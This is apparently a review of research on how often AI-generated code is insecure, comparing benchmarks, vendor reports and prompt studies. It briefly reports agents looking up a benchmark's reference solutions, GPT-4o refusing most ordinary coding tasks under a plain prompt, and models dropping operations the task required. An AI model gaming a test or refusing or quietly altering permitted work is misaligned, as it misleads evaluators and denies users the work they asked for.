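| Generator | Tasks | Working programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models, 1.5 to 33 billion parameters | 899 | 24–60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 899 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 8% |
| Two agents built on open models | 80 | 31% and 34% |

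The upper and lower rows are not directly comparable because SecCodePLT supplied most of the 899 tasks, while the 80 came from CWEval and from Rahman and colleagues themselves. Those 80 tasks are also too few to show whether Claude Opus 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the paper describes its results for frontier models and agents as directional.

Two studies found different rates of insecure code for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably in part because they used tasks in different languages. De Moura and colleagues found that 13% of all its programs worked but were insecure, so at least 13% of its working programs were insecure. Rahman and colleagues put that share at 8%. They took 64 of their 80 tasks from the benchmark that De Moura and colleagues used, but only the ones in Python, C and C++. The difference fits their finding that the task explains far more of the variance in insecurity than the model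 does.

The two agents were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B, each working in a loop of up to ten steps with access to tools. A third of their working solutions were insecure, so the loop evidently didn't make these models reliably write secure code. Both models are small, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that run on frontier models. Using audit pressure to choose among the agents' programs, without any functional tests, still yielded a secure one in 76% of 25 groups, compared with 57% for a random choice.

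### Whole applications and repositories

BaxBench tests complete server applications instead of single functions. It first runs functional tests and then attacks the applications that pass. De Moura and colleagues cite a success rate of around half for these attacks. Lunghi and colleagues report a somewhat lower rate of 41% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is still far above the rates for frontier models on single functions.

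Much of that difference could come from size alone. Suppose each function a model writes has a 6% chance of being insecure, independently of the others. An application with ten functions would then have a $1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 46\%$ chance of containing at least one insecure function. Flaws in real applications are not independent, and some functions carry no risk, but a low rate per function can still lead to a high rate per application.

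Other benchmarks place an agent in an existing project. SecureVibeBench, which Rahman and colleagues call SecureAgentBench, reconstructs situations in which people introduced a vulnerability and gives the agent the same work. SusVibes uses real Python projects. Wang and colleagues found agents looking up its reference solutions, so a SusVibes score may partly measure how well an agent searches unless the tester blocks access to those solutions.

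De Moura and colleagues chose to study single functions because an agent's result also depends on the tools and instructions around the model. A difference between two agents' results may therefore not come entirely from their models.

### Veracode's pass rate

The most widely quoted figure comes from Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026), which found that models passed its security check on an average of 56% of tasks. Veracode has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells security scanning, and it used its own static analyser to label the code.

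Veracode's test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages. Each task is a function in which a comment describing the missing code replaces part of the body. The missing code can be written in at least one secure and one insecure way, and the prompt doesn't mention security. The analyser checks only programs that compile, which nearly all do. Veracode ran no functional tests, but says a manual check of a small sample found almost no programs that were secure only because they failed to do the task.

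| Weakness | Average pass rate | Language | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 87% | Python | 63% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 83% | C# | 58% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% | JavaScript | 57% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% | Java | 30% |

The overall average depends on this mixture of weaknesses. It would have been 85% with only the first two and 14% with only the last two. Veracode picked weaknesses that its analyser can detect accurately, so the choice was not neutral.

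The headline figure also covers fewer models than the report implies. Its conclusion presents 56% as an average over more than 100 models and four rounds of testing, but 56% is exactly the average of the 11 models on the summer 2026 leaderboard. The pass rates for the four weaknesses, which have equal numbers of tasks, average only 49%, so those rates must come from a different and probably larger set of models.

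Veracode attributes the poor results for cross-site scripting and log injection to a limitation of the models' architecture. Preventing these flaws requires knowing which text comes from a user, and a single function may not reveal that. This fairly describes Veracode's tasks, whose designers tried to avoid variable names that give the answer away, but it doesn't show that models can't prevent the flaws. On CWEval, where the prompt identifies the user's input, OpenAI's newest flagship model never made the cross-site scripting mistake in a working program. Log injection was still common on CWEval, so missing information can't fully explain that weakness.

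The report found small differences between kinds of model. Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and smaller ones 51%. Models specialised for coding did no better than general ones. Reasoning models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest, possibly because they are newer on average.

In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average had risen to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Veracode called this a record, up from a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. One task out of 80 is worth 1.25 points, so the best models of October 2026 were not meaningfully better than the best one of October 2025.

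Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares the July and October results by weakness. Weak cryptography went from 87% to 87.4%, SQL injection from 83% to 83.7% and cross-site scripting from 15% to 18%. If the four weaknesses are weighted equally, these changes explain about one point of the overall rise. The other five points must come from log injection or from a change in which models Veracode averaged. The July leaderboard had 11 models and the October round had 18, so the change in models could account for much of the rise.

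### A study funded by Checkmarx

Checkmarx, another company that sells software security products, funded a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. The study tested two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. According to SecurityBrief US, the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx says it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions.

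These ranges imply that between 56% and 75% of each model's working answers were insecure, which is far worse than the results on CWEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies, and about 30% of its working CWEval programs were insecure. Checkmarx benefits from alarming figures, but differences in task difficulty could easily explain the gap without any influence from its funding.

### Why the figures disagree

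| Study | What the percentage counts | How it identifies insecure code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Moura and colleagues | Working but insecure, out of all programs | Security tests | 13–28% for the newest flagships |
| Rahman and colleagues | Insecure, out of working programs | Security tests | 6–8% for frontier models, 24–60% for open ones |
| Veracode, October 2026 | Flagged, out of programs that compile | The company's static analyser | 38% on average |
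| Checkmarx-funded study | Not both working and secure, out of all answers | The flaw each task was designed to expose | 64–76% |

The percentages in the table have different denominators. This matters little when most of a model's programs work, but a lot when few do. About 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's CWEval programs worked and 66% were also secure, so its failure rate is 28% of all programs, 30% of working ones, or 34% if broken programs count as failures too. In Siddiq and colleagues' experiment, about 14% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's programs worked and 6% were also secure, so its failure rate is 8% of all programs, more than half of working ones, or 94% if broken programs count.

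The type of test matters most when it is unclear where the data comes from. A static analyser can flag a function even if its input never comes from an attacker, while a security test finds only weaknesses that someone wrote an attack for.

Task selection probably affects unsafe rates the most. All of these studies use tasks that invite security mistakes, so their percentages don't estimate how much of a developer's everyday code is insecure. The language rankings also depend on which languages each study tests. Java comes last in Veracode's tests, which don't include C, and C comes last in CWEval, which has no Java tasks.

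Ranking models on one benchmark is much more informative than comparing unsafe rates from two different benchmarks. A team that wants an unsafe rate for its own work has to run the candidate models on similar tasks and test the code for the weaknesses that matter to it.

### How the prompt changes the rate

Most of these studies don't mention security in the prompt. Peng and colleagues also tested models on CWEval with a prompt that reminded them to write secure code but named no particular weakness. De Moura and colleagues used only the version without the reminder, so their rates describe what models do by default.

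In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of more detailed guidance. They wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine languages. The first prompt in each pair created a risk by being vague ("implement a login API"), omitting details about where the code would run, or asking for something that conflicts with good security, such as turning off certificate checks. The second prompt kept the same purpose but added security guidance. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each prompt five times, and experts labelled the code with help from static analysers and GPT-5.

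With the first kind of prompt, every model wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time. The rate was highest for vague requests (66%) and lowest for requests that conflicted with security (52%), perhaps because models are more careful when a request is openly dangerous. Guidance reduced the rate by 37% (Qwen3-4B) to 45% (Claude Sonnet 4). Ma and colleagues didn't report functional tests, so some of the safer code may not have worked.

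The benefit was smallest for the conflicting requests, where the net improvement was 12 percentage points. In 19% of these cases, the answer was secure without guidance but vulnerable with it. The paper treats these cases as regressions caused by the guidance, but chance could produce just as many. If 48% of answers were secure without guidance, 40% were vulnerable with it, and the two answers in a pair were unrelated, then $0.48 \times 0.40 = 19\%$ of pairs would look like regressions. So the result doesn't show that guidance made any particular program less secure.

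Two older models responded less well to general advice. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B on 424 Python tasks under five different instructions. The simplest told the model only that it was a senior software engineer and should solve the task. Others added a required format, a request for secure code, the names of published security standards, or a warning that attackers might use the program. Bandit and CodeQL scanned the generated code.

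The security instructions did not consistently reduce the share of programs with a finding. For GPT-4o, stronger prompts lowered the rate of high-severity findings from 20.8% to 13.6% but raised the rate of low-severity findings from 32% to 43.5%. This may still be a worthwhile trade, since the flaws behind low-severity warnings often do little harm. Static analysers also miss most flaws caused by a missing check, so the scans could have overlooked some of the improvement.

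Changing the prompt affected the number of usable answers far more than the findings. GPT-4o refused or gave no valid code for 338 of the 424 tasks with the simplest prompt, compared with 37 to 52 with the more structured prompts. A comparison of vulnerability rates would therefore cover 86 programs for the simplest prompt and more than 370 for each of the others. If the model had refused the riskiest tasks, a better prompt could raise the measured rate just by getting the model to attempt them.

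Urmi and colleagues also found that stricter prompts sometimes led a model to remove or rewrite a dangerous operation that the task explicitly required. The scanner then flagged nothing, but the program no longer did what the user asked. A team that adds a security instruction to its prompts should therefore rerun its functional tests as well as its security checks.
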